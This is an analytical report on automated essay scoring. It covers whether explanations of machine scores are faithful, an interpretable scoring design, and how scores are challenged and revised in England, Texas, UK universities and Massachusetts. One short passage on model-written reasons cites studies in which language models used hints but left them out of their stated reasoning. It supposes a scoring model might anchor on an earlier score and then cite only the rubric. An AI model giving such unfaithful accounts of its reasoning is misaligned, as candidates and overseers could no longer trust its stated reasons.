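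An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the score. A plausible explanation sounds right but may not be faithful. Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they test faithfulness indirectly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models, so measuring faithfulness remains an open problem.

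*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes two common tests for highlighted text. A sufficiency test keeps only the highlighted words and checks whether the model's output stays about the same. A comprehensiveness test removes those words and checks whether the output changes. If removing the highlighted sentences lowers an essay's score from 4.0 to 2.1, they probably mattered. If the score falls only to 3.9, the highlighting missed most of what produced it.

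In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) ran a removal test on models that scored transcripts of mathematics lessons from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. They used SHAP to pick the ten most influential sentences for fine-tuned models such as BERT, and had general models such as Llama and Qwen list their own ten. They then removed the sentences one by one and had the same model score the transcript again.

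The SHAP lists and the models' own lists shared only one or two sentences on average. Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more faithful, but their figures do not clearly support this. Averaged across the models, each removal lowered the score by 0.018 points with SHAP and 0.017 with the models' own lists. The largest average change, 0.039, came from the biggest model, Qwen3 235B, with its own list. SHAP did better when the team tested both kinds of list on the fine-tuned models, but the general models had made their lists to explain their own scores.

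Removing random sentences had almost no effect on the scores, so both methods did identify sentences that mattered more. But removing those sentences made only a tiny difference on a seven-point scale, and the fine-tuned models were no more accurate than a program that gives every lesson the same score. An engine that scores essays well would provide a better test of the methods.

### What would have earned more?

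A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. The invented essay would reach 3.5, which rounds up to a 4, with 75 more words, a vocabulary level 0.6 higher, or three fewer errors per 100 words. The CJEU suggested this kind of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

A testing body can produce counterfactuals for any engine, even one that nobody can inspect, by changing the answer and scoring it again. If the engine sometimes gives the same answer different scores, the testing body needs to score each version more than once. The result is reliable for the change it tried, but thousands of other changes might also have changed the score.

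The smallest change that would have raised an essay's score can be bad advice. A student who learns that 75 more words would have earned a 4 may pad the next essay. But the same information is useful in a dispute, because it is evidence that the scoring engine rewards length, which the rubric does not mention.

Asking a language model what would have changed its own decision is less reliable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on judging whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. Each model gave an answer, edited the text as little as possible to reverse that answer, and then judged the edited text. The edit counted as a faithful explanation if the model's answer changed.

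Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. Asking a model to identify its key reasons before editing made the edits smaller and closer to what people considered relevant, but the explanations were less faithful because the edits were generally less likely to reverse the answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) also describes such explanations as unreliable. None of this work involved exam scoring, but a testing body can avoid the problem by testing each suggested change in its scoring engine before showing it to a candidate.

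### Reasons written by a language model

A general model can write a convincing paragraph supporting almost any score. Williamson quotes Naismith and colleagues' warning that GPT-4's reasons may rationalize scores that really rest on "biasing features". *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarizes experiments in which models used hints to reach their answers but left the hints out of their stated reasoning. In scoring, a model might shift its score toward an earlier score in the prompt, then give reasons based only on the rubric.

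Having the model write its reasons before the score does not solve this. The reasons can then influence the score, but something unstated may have shaped the reasons. One test is to interrupt the model partway through its reasoning and ask for the score. If that score matches the one it gives after reasoning in full, the rest of the reasoning probably did not produce it.

Written reasons are still popular because they are easy to relate to a rubric. In *The X-AIssessment Assistant*, Keulemans, Meller and colleagues built a prototype for university teachers that gives a written reason for each criterion. They chose this over highlighting words because earlier research suggested that reasons tied to the assessment criteria were more promising. The prototype also shows a graph of the model's confidence and how well its scores matched human scores in previous years. The team acknowledges that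 the written reasons do not directly reveal how the model reached its scores.

Seven teaching assistants tried the prototype. Four worried about the workload, because the short explanations added up to a lot of reading. Three expected it to save time on formal matters such as language and referencing, and one said they could "almost blindly accept" its judgement on these. They kept this preference even after learning that the model agreed with people less on language than on content. The group was small and included no candidates, but its reaction suggests that publishing accuracy figures may not be enough to make people take those figures into account.

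### An engine designed to be explained

Instead of explaining an opaque engine afterwards, developers can build one whose steps people can follow. In 2023, the US National Center for Education Statistics ran a competition to score written mathematics answers. Several entries came close to human accuracy, but none met the criteria for interpretability. Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Design of Interpretable Automated Scoring for Large-Scale Educational Assessments*, argue that researchers had largely neglected to ask who needs explanations and why. They identify three groups:

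- **Test-takers** need to trust that a high-stakes score is fair and justified, and they or their representatives need to be able to find errors. On practice tests, they also need feedback they can learn from.
- **Developers** need to know what evidence the engine detects reliably, which parts they can reuse for new questions, and where it has become biased or out of date.
- **Test users**, such as schools, administrators and policymakers, need evidence that the engine's features and logic match the rubric and the ability the test is meant to measure.

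From these needs, the team derives four principles:

- **Faithful.** The explanation accurately reflects the calculation behind the score.
- **Grounded.** The engine starts from features that people can understand and identify in the answer or the task.
- **Traceable.** Scoring consists of well-defined steps with clear inputs.
- **Interchangeable.** A person can do any of the steps and replace the engine's result with their own.

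A language model's written reasons for a score fail this standard because they may not reflect how the model chose the score. Highlighted words and confidence values also fail because they don't let anyone follow the scoring step by step or correct an individual step.

The team's own system, AnalyticScore, scores answers of one to five sentences. One example question asks how pandas and koalas are similar and how both differ from pythons. First, a language model reads many student answers and lists 15 short statements that are common in them and help tell them apart. For each new answer, a model then labels every statement as directly present, partly present or absent. Finally, a regression gives each label a weight and adds the weights:

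total = Σ wᵢ,ₗ

Here wᵢ,ₗ is the weight for statement i when it has label l. A set of thresholds converts the total into a score. The system learns the weights and thresholds from human scores, which the first two steps do not use.

Suppose an answer's labels have weights of 1.2, 0.5 and −0.4. The total is 1.3 and two points require 1.5, so the answer gets one point. If a reviewer finds that the second statement is directly present, they can change its label to one with a weight of 1.0, which raises the total to 1.8 and the score to two. The system uses the same calculation to produce "if instead" explanations for the candidate.

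Kim and colleagues tested the system on ten science and reading questions from a public collection of schoolchildren's answers. The table gives the average quadratic weighted kappa.

| | Science | Informational reading | Literature | All ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scorers | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Best opaque engine overall (fine-tuned Llama with the rubric) | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
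| AnalyticScore | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 with the rubric and scored examples | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

The engine that gave explanations people can follow had a kappa 0.06 lower than the best opaque engine. That difference may be acceptable in science, but neither engine came close to human scorers on literature.

The labelling step is also less transparent than the rest, because a language model does it and nobody can see how it chooses a label, but a candidate can check the label against their answer. To test whether the labels were reasonable, the team had seven people label 150 pairs of answers and statements. A small model the team had trained for the task agreed well with the majority view, with kappas of 0.90 in science, 0.72 in informational reading and 0.81 in literature. Agreement was much weaker on which statements were partly present, so most disputes would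 probably be about those.

The design's 15 statements come from what students commonly write, so a correct but original point may match none of them and earn nothing. The candidate could at least see this in the explanation. The design is harder to apply to essays, because qualities such as organization and style are not statements that a model can find in the text. Kim and colleagues have shown that the approach can work for short answers, but someone would need to build and test a version for essays.

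### Do examiners give their real reasons?

Human explanations can also be justifications that people construct after deciding. *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (Talsania, Shah and Dhage, 2026), a student research workshop paper from the Association for Computational Linguistics, studied ten expert tutors who marked 100 stories by secondary school students. The tutors' 400 sets of marks included scores on ten criteria, written comments and the passages they cited as evidence.

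Talsania and colleagues built a formula that reconstructs how much of a mark the tutor's criteria and cited passages support. Removing one of the most important criteria, such as description or characters, lowered the reconstructed mark by about 25 percent on average, but removing cited passages had little effect. They conclude that tutors may have added the passages mainly to justify a mark they had already decided on.

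The formula explains much of this contrast, because it gives every passage the mark for its criterion and then takes the average. If a tutor awards 3 out of 4 for description and cites four passages, each counts as 0.75. Removing three of them leaves the average at 0.75, whatever role they played in the tutor's thinking. The researchers also caution that their analysis does not show what caused the marks.

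In the same paper, the numbers of passages that tutors cited under each criterion explained only 16 percent of the variation in total marks. One tutor cited four passages about the characters in a story but gave only a third of the available marks, and elsewhere gave full marks for theme while citing a single passage. These results fit older psychological research, cited in the paper, which found that people often cannot report accurately what drove their judgements. They do not prove that tutors found their reasons after deciding the marks, since a tutor may cite several passages because they are weak.

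It would be unfair to reject a scoring engine only because its explanations are not perfectly faithful, since an examiner's stated reasons may not have caused the mark either. Those reasons are still useful because a second examiner can check them against the essay and the rubric and decide whether the mark is defensible. Candidates need a faithful account of what the engine did if they want to find a fault in it, but a fresh reading by an expert may be more useful if they want to know whether the score is right.

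### One essay explained in four ways

In an invented example, a student writes an essay arguing that schools should start later and gets 3 out of 6. The rubric gives credit for answering an opposing view. The essay does this in its third paragraph, which discusses the difficulties for working parents and suggests a solution. But it uses no stock phrase such as "some people argue", so the scoring engine doesn't detect the answer to an opposing view.

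The engine uses a checklist. It gives 1.0 for a clear position, 1.2 for two reasons with evidence, 0 for not answering an opposing view, 0.4 for a partly effective conclusion and −0.3 for language errors. The total is 2.3, which results in a score of 3, because a 3 requires at least 2.0 and a 4 requires 3.0.

| Explanation | What the student receives | Does it help the student find the error? |
|---|---|---|
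| Points by criterion | Argument 2.2, organization 0.4, language −0.3 | Slightly. The student can see how the points divide, but not that one item is missing. |
| Highlighted words | "Because" and "the study found" in green, six misspelled words in red | No. The third paragraph has no highlighting, but neither does most of the essay. |
| Checklist with a counterfactual | "Answer to an opposing view: not found. If found, the total would be 3.2 and the score 4." | Yes. The student can point to the third paragraph. |
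| Reasons written by a language model | "The position is clear and the reasons are relevant, but the argument needs more depth." | No. The comment would fit almost any essay with a 3. |

The written reasons would have helped if they had included the claim that the essay ignores opposing views. Even an unfaithful explanation can expose a mistake if it contains a specific claim the student can check. But correcting that claim might not change the score, because the model may have based the score on something else. A reviewer using the checklist can correct one entry and recalculate the score.

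The checklist would not reveal every kind of error. If the engine deducts too much for spelling, every entry could be correct and the score still unfair. Comparison with sample essays would be more useful for finding that error. If the upload had cut off the last page, the student would need to see the text the engine received.

### Coaching, reusable questions and trade secrets

Detailed explanations make it easier to coach students to write for the scoring engine. Four candidates who shared their exact predicted scores and feature values could usually work out every number in the invented formula by solving four equations. A breakdown that lists 1.6 points for 400 words immediately reveals the weight for length. Williamson cites 2012 guidance warning that students who know a machine will score their work are likely to concentrate on what it can analyse.

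The harm in telling students what earns points depends on the feature. Students who learn that evidence earns points may use more of it, which is good, but those who learn that length earns points may add padding. If a testing body has to keep a feature secret to stop students from exploiting it, the feature is probably a poor substitute for the quality in the rubric, and replacing it would be better than hiding it. In the meantime, the testing body could show students which checklist items the engine found without publishing the weights.

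Explaining a score is riskier when a test reuses its questions, because the explanation could help later candidates answer them. England's exam boards write new papers for each session, so they risk little by explaining the scoring of an old one. Duolingo's test, however, draws on a bank of questions. For such a test, the 15 statements that AnalyticScore looks for would come close to an answer key. The testing body could instead publish sample answers to retired questions and let candidates view the explanation of their own answer under supervision, without taking a copy. This protects the question less well if many candidates ask, since each can remember part of what they saw.

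Williamson notes that companies that sell scoring engines are often unwilling to disclose how the engines work. In the EU, a trade secret does not automatically justify refusing an explanation. Much of what a candidate needs to know also reveals nothing about the formula. This includes the text the engine received, any transcription errors, and whether a person read the answer.

A testing body could give an independent reviewer confidential access to the engine. The reviewer could check the text and features the engine used and test how changes to the answer affect the score. They could then tell the candidate, for example, that the engine had missed the third paragraph, without revealing any weights. Because the candidate must trust the reviewer's account, the reviewer should not depend on the testing body or the engine's supplier for future work. The testing body must also keep the exact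 version of the engine that produced the score, since suppliers update their models.

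## How does a test-taker get a score revised?

A revision is a change to a score that the testing body has already issued. Somebody with the authority to make that change has to look at the answer again first. In Texas, a person rescores the disputed answer, which means scoring it a second time. In England, the mark changes only if a reviewer finds an error in the original marking.

Ofqual (2026) sets out the rules for England in its guide for schools and colleges. For Texas, this section relies on the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*, a page of instructions for school districts, and on reporting by The Dallas Morning News.

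| | England (GCSEs and A levels) | Texas (STAAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask? | The school or college; candidates who entered privately may ask directly | The school district, for itself or for a parent |
| What does it cost? | Each exam board sets and publishes its own fees | $50, unless the score rises |
| When is the deadline? | Each exam board sets its own | The end of the period in which districts check their results data |
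| Who looks at the answer? | A specially trained reviewer who took no part in the original marking | A human scorer |
| Does that person see the first score? | Yes | The instructions do not say |
| Can the score fall? | Yes | No |
| What comes next? | Two stages of appeal to the exam board, then a check of its procedures by Ofqual | The instructions describe no further stage |

Texas uses the same request form and $50 charge for TELPAS, its test of English for students still learning the language. Districts can have both the spoken and written answers rescored.

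### England's search for errors

GCSEs (which most students take at 16) and A levels (at 18) share one review system. A school can get a copy of the marked script and the mark scheme before deciding whether to ask for a review. Most exam boards refuse review requests from students, so a school that decides against a review must let the student appeal against that decision.

The reviewer starts from the original marking and must correct any administrative error, such as a missed question or a wrong total, and any wrong mark on a question with only one right answer. For an essay, the reviewer asks whether a trained examiner who applied the mark scheme properly and used reasonable academic judgement could have given the original mark. If so, the mark stands, even if the reviewer would have given a different one.

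In a hypothetical example, a reviewer would give an essay 20 marks out of 30 but considers anything from 16 to 24 defensible. An original mark of 17 would therefore stand. The reviewer would treat an original mark of 13 as an error and re-mark the essay at 20, which would leave that student three marks ahead of the one whose examiner made a smaller mistake.

That is hard to defend to the student with 17. But if reviewers marked each essay afresh, every student whose school asked for a review would get a second chance at a lenient examiner, while equally deserving students whose schools didn't ask would keep their first result. England's rule limits that advantage by leaving reasonable marks alone.

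The rule also exposes reviewers to anchoring, because they need to know the original mark to judge whether it is reasonable. Some may find a 15 acceptable partly because they have already seen it. An exam board could reduce this risk by having reviewers write down the range of marks they consider defensible before they see the original mark.

Exam boards must give reasons for the outcome of every review. A school that still disagrees can appeal, first to an officer of the exam board and then to a panel that includes someone independent of the board. The school then has 15 working days to apply to Ofqual. Ofqual checks whether the board followed the rules, but it does not re-mark the work and cannot order a new grade. Nobody can appeal against a grade boundary.

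Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) gives the latest figures, which are for summer 2025. Schools challenged 243,150 GCSE grades, or 4.3 percent of those awarded. Reviews raised 24.1 percent of the challenged grades and lowered less than 0.1 percent. The combined results for A levels and the smaller AS qualifications were almost identical. Ofqual will publish the summer 2026 figures on December 10.

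Individual marks fell much more often than grades did. Among the GCSE papers and other components that reviewers checked, 26 percent of marks rose and 11 percent fell. Grades probably fell less often mainly because schools chose to challenge results just below a grade boundary. If a grade runs from 50 to 59 marks and a student has 59, one extra mark raises the grade, but it takes a loss of ten to lower it. Schools most often challenged GCSE grade 3, one below the grade 4 that students often need for further study and jobs.

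A low rate of changes does not mean that the original marking was consistent. Marking reviews changed the mark in 17 percent of about 42,700 cases on one widely taken GCSE English language paper, and in 76 percent of about 235 cases on one economics paper. Essay marking is less consistent than most marking, but an English examiner can defend a wider range of marks, so more of the original marks stand under the rule. Schools may also request more English reviews that are unlikely to succeed, because so much depends on passing the subject.

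Reviews of marking are fairly quick. Exam boards allow themselves 20 days for an ordinary review, and in 2025 they took an average of 6.3 days for GCSEs and 4.5 for A levels. Students who need the outcome for a place in further or higher education can have a priority review. For 2026, the boards aimed to finish priority reviews by September 3. The admissions service advises universities to hold places open until that date.

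### The Texas record

Texas districts rarely asked for rescoring before the state introduced its scoring engine in December 2023. Menchaca reports 2,758 requests to rescore written answers on the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth to media coverage and to superintendents talking to one another.

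In 2024, Dallas asked for a review of more than 4,600 answers, and about 43 percent gained points. (This is more than the number of requests in the whole state that spring, so the two figures must measure different things.) In 2025, it sent 5,420 tests for rescoring, and 35 percent received higher scores. Alpine, a West Texas district with about 900 students, sent a sample of 79, and about 37 percent rose. In the first data from Arlington, scores rose for a quarter of the rescored students in grades 3 to 8, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram.

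By late July 2025, districts across the state had submitted roughly 21,600 tests for rescoring, and 28 percent of the scores had changed. Scores rose on about 70 percent of the third-grade tests submitted statewide and on 85 percent of the roughly 450 submitted in Dallas. Nearly 40 percent of the Dallas third-grade scores rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale.

In 2026, the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores, about twice as many as the year before. But requests tripled, so the share that succeeded fell to about 21 percent.

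State officials point out that raised scores are a small share of the total. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) puts the changes at less than 0.5 percent of all written answers on that spring's reading tests, which more than 3.2 million students took. Like the 35 percent in Dallas, this figure is not an error rate. Treating it as one assumes that a second scorer would have agreed with the first on every answer that nobody asked to have rescored.

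### What a rate of raised scores proves

Some scores would rise on a second reading even if nothing were wrong with the first. Suppose two equally good scorers give exactly the same score to 65 percent of essays, and neither is stricter than the other. They differ on the remaining 35 percent, and the second score is higher on half of those:

share raised = (1 − a) / 2 = (1 − 0.65) / 2 = 17.5 percent

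Here, *a* is the rate of exact agreement. Another 17.5 percent would get a lower second score. Rescoring in Texas cannot lower a score, so the district would learn only that those scores had not changed.

Districts don't pick tests at random, and a teacher who knows the student and the rubric can often spot an essay that deserved more. Let q be the share of all essays that a second scorer would raise, and let k be how many times likelier a district is to send in one of those than any other essay. Then

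share raised = q × k / (q × k + 1 − q)

If q is 17.5 percent, the formula gives the value of k that would produce each Texas figure with no fault in the first scoring.

| Rescored tests | Share raised | k needed |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2026 | 21% | 1.2 |
| Texas, 2025 | 28% | 1.8 |
| Dallas, 2025 | 35% | 2.5 |
| Alpine, 2025 | 37% | 2.8 |
| Dallas, 2024 | 43% | 3.6 |
| Texas third grade, 2025 | 70% | 11 |
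| Dallas third grade, 2025 | 85% | 27 |

Ordinary disagreement and moderately good selection of essays could therefore explain the statewide totals and the overall results in Dallas and Alpine. The fall in the success rate between 2025 and 2026 fits this explanation. Districts sent in about 43,000 more requests and won about 7,000 more increases, so roughly one in six of the additional requests succeeded. This is close to the model's rate for essays chosen at random, as one would expect if districts sent in their best cases first.

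The values of k depend on the assumed rate of agreement. If two good scorers agreed on 80 percent of essays, only 10 percent would rise on a random second reading, and Dallas would have needed a k of nearly 5 in 2025. But the true agreement rate could also be below 65 percent, because the Texas essay scale has many possible scores, which makes exact agreement harder.

Another assumption of the model is that scores can move up or down, but a second scorer who disagrees with a zero can only give a higher score. If a district sent in only zeros and the two scorers agreed on 65 percent of them, the other 35 percent would rise even if the district had no skill in choosing and the engine was not at fault. Zeros were among the results that worried Texas districts most, so this could explain part of their success.

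The third-grade results are much harder to explain in this way. When disagreement is symmetrical, no more than half of a random set of essays can rise, however often the scorers disagree. Reaching 70 or 85 percent requires very good selection, many scores at the bottom of the scale, or a first scoring that was too strict. The size of the increases in Dallas is stronger evidence than their number. A district that selects well can find essays scored 4 points too low, but only if they exist, and two competent scorers should rarely be that far apart on a 10-point scale.

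Even so, the figures do not show that the engine was at fault. It may have scored some common kind of third-grade essay incorrectly, but the human rescorers may also have applied the rubric more generously than the spring scorers did. Some of the original scores also came from people. In 2025, a state official told Alpine's superintendent that districts had challenged both human and machine scores, and attributed the changes to the scoring scale and the variability of judging writing.

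Human scorers had given 42 percent of the scores that rose in 2026. Relative to the number of answers each scored, human scores rose about twice as often as the engine's. This comparison is unfair to the human scorers, who get many of the hardest answers. A better one would need the number of human scores and engine scores that were challenged, including those that did not change.

### What a blind random sample would show

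The state could learn much more by rescoring essays that nobody had complained about. It might draw 2,000 third-grade essays at random and give them to trained scorers who cannot see the first score or tell whether it came from a machine. Random selection avoids the bias of choosing essays that seem likely to gain points, and hiding the first score keeps it from influencing the second. The state would also have to record decreases as well as increases.

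If the first scoring was as strict as the second, about as many scores should fall as rise. With 2,000 essays and 65 percent agreement, the share that rose and the share that fell would normally differ by less than 2.6 percentage points by chance. A result of 22 percent up and 13 percent down would be clear evidence that the first scoring was stricter. If the state ran the same check separately on similar essays first scored by people and by the engine, it could see whether only one of them was too strict.

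Such a study would still measure only a difference between scorers. Senior scorers could decide which scorer was right by discussing the disputed essays and agreeing on a score for each, as examiners in England do for seeds. Texas already sends a random sample of answers to people during live scoring, so it could answer part of the question with little extra work by publishing the results by grade, including increases and decreases.

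### What the appeal court decided

In August 2024, five Texas districts, joined by another 28, sued to stop the state from publishing its A-to-F ratings of schools, which depend heavily on test results. They argued, among other things, that automated scoring had made the tests unreliable, and their witnesses described how often scores rose when people rescored selected tests. A trial court blocked the ratings.

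On July 3, 2025, the Fifteenth Court of Appeals ruled for the state in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District*. The majority discounted the raised scores, reasoning that written answers do not have precise scores and that a second reading does not settle which scorer was right. It held that only expert testimony could show that the scoring was unreliable, and the districts had offered none. The state had presented several experts, including Andrew Ho of Harvard, who testified that the engine predicted human scores better than a second human scorer would.

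The court was right about a single changed score, and about how often scores rose among tests that districts had chosen. But rescoring a random sample could still be informative. If many more scores rose than fell, that would show that one scorer was stricter than the other, and senior scorers could then examine the disputed essays.

The districts had asked for some of the data an expert would need, including records of rescoring requests from 2021 to 2024. The majority compared the request to fishing in a pond of millions of test answers. One judge of the Fifteenth Court of Appeals agreed that the trial court should not have blocked the ratings but dissented from the dismissal of the claim about scoring. The judge thought it unfair to dismiss that claim for lack of expert evidence, because the districts had repeatedly asked the state for evidence and received none.

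The ruling is therefore a limited endorsement of the engine. The court decided that the districts had not shown that the education commissioner exceeded his legal powers. State law does not specify whether people or machines must score the tests, and the commissioner had obtained the independent expert approval that the law requires. No court has compared the engine's scores with the disputed essays.

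### Who asks when asking costs money

A Texas district pays $50 for each request that fails to raise a score. With a success rate of 35 percent, Dallas would have owed about $176,000 for its 2025 requests, or about $93 for each score that rose. If districts paid for every unsuccessful request in 2026, they spent about $2.6 million statewide.

The fee is far above the average cost of having a person score an answer. In 2024, students wrote about 15.8 million answers, and the engine scored about three-quarters of them. The state estimated that replacing the engine with people would cost $15 million to $20 million, or between $1.30 and $1.70 for each answer the engine scored. The fee seems better suited to discouraging requests than to covering the cost of a second reading, although handling single requests surely costs more than scoring in bulk, and a fee does discourage hopeless requests.

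Ben Jones, the principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, told The Dallas Morning News that parents there were unlikely to risk $50 to have a test rescored, because the vast majority of students come from low-income families. The district took on that risk and submitted 59 of the school's tests, and 22 scores rose. Seven students went from failing their English test to passing it. Some of them no longer had to take remedial English, and one could stay in an athletics class with the basketball team.

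Those seven students benefited because their superintendent was willing to spend the money. Many districts were already running deficits, according to *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right* (Cave, 2025), an article for a Texas teachers' association. A student with the same essay in one of those districts might have kept the failing score.

Districts also have their own interests, because test scores affect their ratings and, in some places, teachers' pay. A district that can afford 500 requests may use them on scores that would improve its rating, which may not be the ones that matter most to students. A parent puts the child first but usually knows less about the rubric and still has to go through the district.

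The refund reduces the burden of the fee but does not remove the inequality between families. At the 2025 statewide success rate, a family that paid for its own request had a 72 percent chance of losing $50. A family with money to spare could more easily take that risk for a chance at a diploma. The rule that scores cannot fall makes a request safer, but it also means that students who ask gain on average even when the first scoring was sound. In England, a student who asks risks a lower mark, which makes the system more even-handed but may deter cautious students with good cases.

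English schools also decide which reviews to request, and exam boards may charge for them. The number of corrections depends heavily on how often schools request reviews. Qualifications Wales' *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* shows that schools in Wales challenged 1.4 percent of GCSE grades in summer 2025, about a third of the English rate. Reviews changed 0.3 percent of all Welsh GCSE grades and 1.0 percent of English ones. Challenges succeeded at a similar rate in both countries, so more reviews in Wales would probably have changed more grades. It is unclear why Welsh schools request fewer reviews, and fees are only one possible reason.

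A score can be revised without a request. Texas now automatically rescores essays by students one point short of the next level, and districts can still request more rescoring, according to Texas Education Agency notices. An annual check of the results reached more students in 2026 than all the requests did. Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, reports that experts rescored very short typed answers on more than 1.6 million reading tests and gave about 27,200 students extra credit. The engine had not scored any of those answers. Students received the credit without having to notice an error or wait for a district to decide whether a correction was worth $50.

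### Academic judgement at UK universities

University students in the UK can challenge how a university reached a mark, but generally not whether the work deserved it. Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints in England and Wales, cannot consider any part of a complaint that concerns academic judgement. Courts have also long refused to say what mark or class of degree a student deserves.

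The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. A decision does not qualify merely because an academic made it. The OIA can step in if a lecturer adds up the marks wrongly or ignores the university's own procedure, but not if the lecturer reads a dissertation carefully and thinks its argument is weak, even if another lecturer would disagree.

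Jim Dickinson argues in *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (Wonkhe, 2026) that machine scoring could weaken this protection. The rule assumes that an expert has looked at the work and formed a view. Whether a person or a machine decided the mark is a question of fact, which the OIA can investigate. If a lecturer only approved a mark a model proposed, the student could argue that nobody exercised the judgement the rule protects.

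A case from July 2025 hints at how such disputes may go. A business student complained that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, relying on the marker's description of the marking rather than an AI detection tool's result, and the OIA accepted this as reasonable. Dickinson expects that defence to become harder once AI is an official part of marking, because lecturers could no longer say they had not used it and would have to explain what they had contributed.

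The argument is plausible, but it doesn't mean that any use of AI removes the protection. A lecturer who marks an essay first and then compares the result with a machine's has clearly formed a view. A lecturer who reads the essay properly after seeing the machine's mark and decides to keep that mark has also formed a view, although anchoring may have influenced it. Universities are most at risk if they use AI to reduce the time lecturers spend reading. They would need evidence of real review, such as the lecturer's own notes or a first mark recorded before the machine's appeared.

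Even if the student won on this point, the OIA could not decide what mark the essay deserved, because that is a matter of academic judgement. The natural remedy would be for an academic to mark the work properly. The new mark might be no higher, and the student could not contest it on its merits.

### Appeals after a machine has scored first

According to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026), Bauckham, the head of England's exam regulator Ofqual, told a parliamentary committee in January 2026 that the current appeals system for school exams would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker. He also said that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark.

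Reviewers have to decide whether the original marker used reasonable academic judgement, which is harder when the marker is a scoring engine. An examiner's ticks and comments can help, since a note such as "no counter-argument" may reveal that the examiner missed a paragraph. An engine may leave only a number. A reviewer could still ask whether a reasonable examiner might have given that number, but a defensible mark would then pass even if the engine had produced it by counting words.

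Candidates might reasonably object to that outcome. Reviewers leave an examiner's mark in place if it is within the reasonable range, because a qualified person has judged the essay and one sound judgement should not replace another. If an engine gave the mark, the reviewer may be the first person to read the essay. When that reviewer would have given it 20 but lets the engine's 17 stand as reasonable, the engine gets the benefit of the doubt that the rule was meant to give examiners.

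Texas shows that appeals against machine scores can work on a large scale if a person scores the answer again. The rescorer doesn't need to know how the engine works or find a fault in it. England could do the same for marks given by an engine, and look for marking errors only in marks given by examiners. Anyone reviewing an engine's mark would then have no reason to see it before giving their own.

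Fresh marking would bring back the element of luck that England's rule limits, because students who asked would get a second try at a favourable mark. Letting marks fall as well as rise would make this fairer, but students who didn't ask would still get only one try. Fresh marking could also be expensive. Schools challenged 4.6 percent of all GCSE, AS and A level grades in summer 2025, when examiners had marked the work. If families trusted an engine less than an examiner, or if the first human reading were free, that share could rise several times over. The exam boards would have to find examiners for those readings in the few weeks between results day and the start of the university term.

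## What happens when a fault affects many scores at once?

An appeal corrects only the score of the person who makes it. This works well enough when errors are separate, but not when one fault has caused them all. Suppose a fault lowers 1,400 scores, 2 percent of the students appeal, and every appeal succeeds. Then 28 students get the right score and 1,372 keep the wrong one. The reviewers handling the 28 appeals may not realise that the errors have a common cause.

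### The Massachusetts essays

In 2025, about 1,400 of the 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts state test, MCAS, got wrong scores because of what the state's education department (DESE) called a temporary technical issue. A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some scores did not fit the essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, told Boston.com (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*) that of three essays, one was off by one point and another by two. The third had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

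Essays are worth seven points in grades 3 to 5, where the English test has 44 or 48 points, according to DESE's *Using MCAS Early Release Data* (2025). The student who wrote the third essay therefore lost at least an eighth of the available points because of the error.

The fault affected 1,400 essays in 145 districts. DESE described this as an average of one or two students per district, but the average was almost ten essays per district, and no student writes more than two. DESE may have meant that the typical district had one or two affected students, while a few districts had many more.

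| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 23 | DESE trains schools to use the early results, which include the text of about half the essays in grades 3 to 8 |
| Mid-July | The Lowell teacher reports the scores to the principal and district leaders |
| Early August | DESE considers the issue resolved, after its contractor, Cognia, has investigated and rescored the affected essays |
| August 6 | Districts receive preliminary results, and the official period for reporting discrepancies begins |
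| August 11 | The reporting period ends |
| Late September | DESE publishes the official results |

DESE told Boston.com that it had learned of the problem during the discrepancy period. But DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) puts the start of that period about three weeks after the teacher's report. The department may have been using the term loosely to mean the whole summer. If the official dates are right, the teacher found the fault, probably by reading the early results, before the official procedure for finding faults had begun.

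That procedure was not designed for wrong scores. The 2025 training listed missing results, wrong student numbers and wrong participation status as examples of discrepancies. A year after the error, the discrepancy categories in DESE's *MCAS Early Release Data* (2026) were student numbers, accommodations, participation status and duplicate records. Schools are also not allowed to share early results outside their own district, so two districts that each had one strange score could not compare them.

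### Why a 10 percent sample may not be enough

In grades 3 to 8, people rescore 10 percent of the essays after the engine. If the sample was random and the fault was confined to those grades, they should have read about 140 of the affected essays, and almost certainly between 118 and 162. Even a fault in just 20 essays would escape such a sample entirely only 12 percent of the time:

chance of missing every essay = 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

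Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people check 10 percent of essays may not be enough for high-stakes results. Checking 20 percent would cut the chance of missing all 20 essays to about 1 percent. But it would not have solved the problem in Massachusetts if scorers had already read 140 of the affected essays and nobody had recognised the fault.

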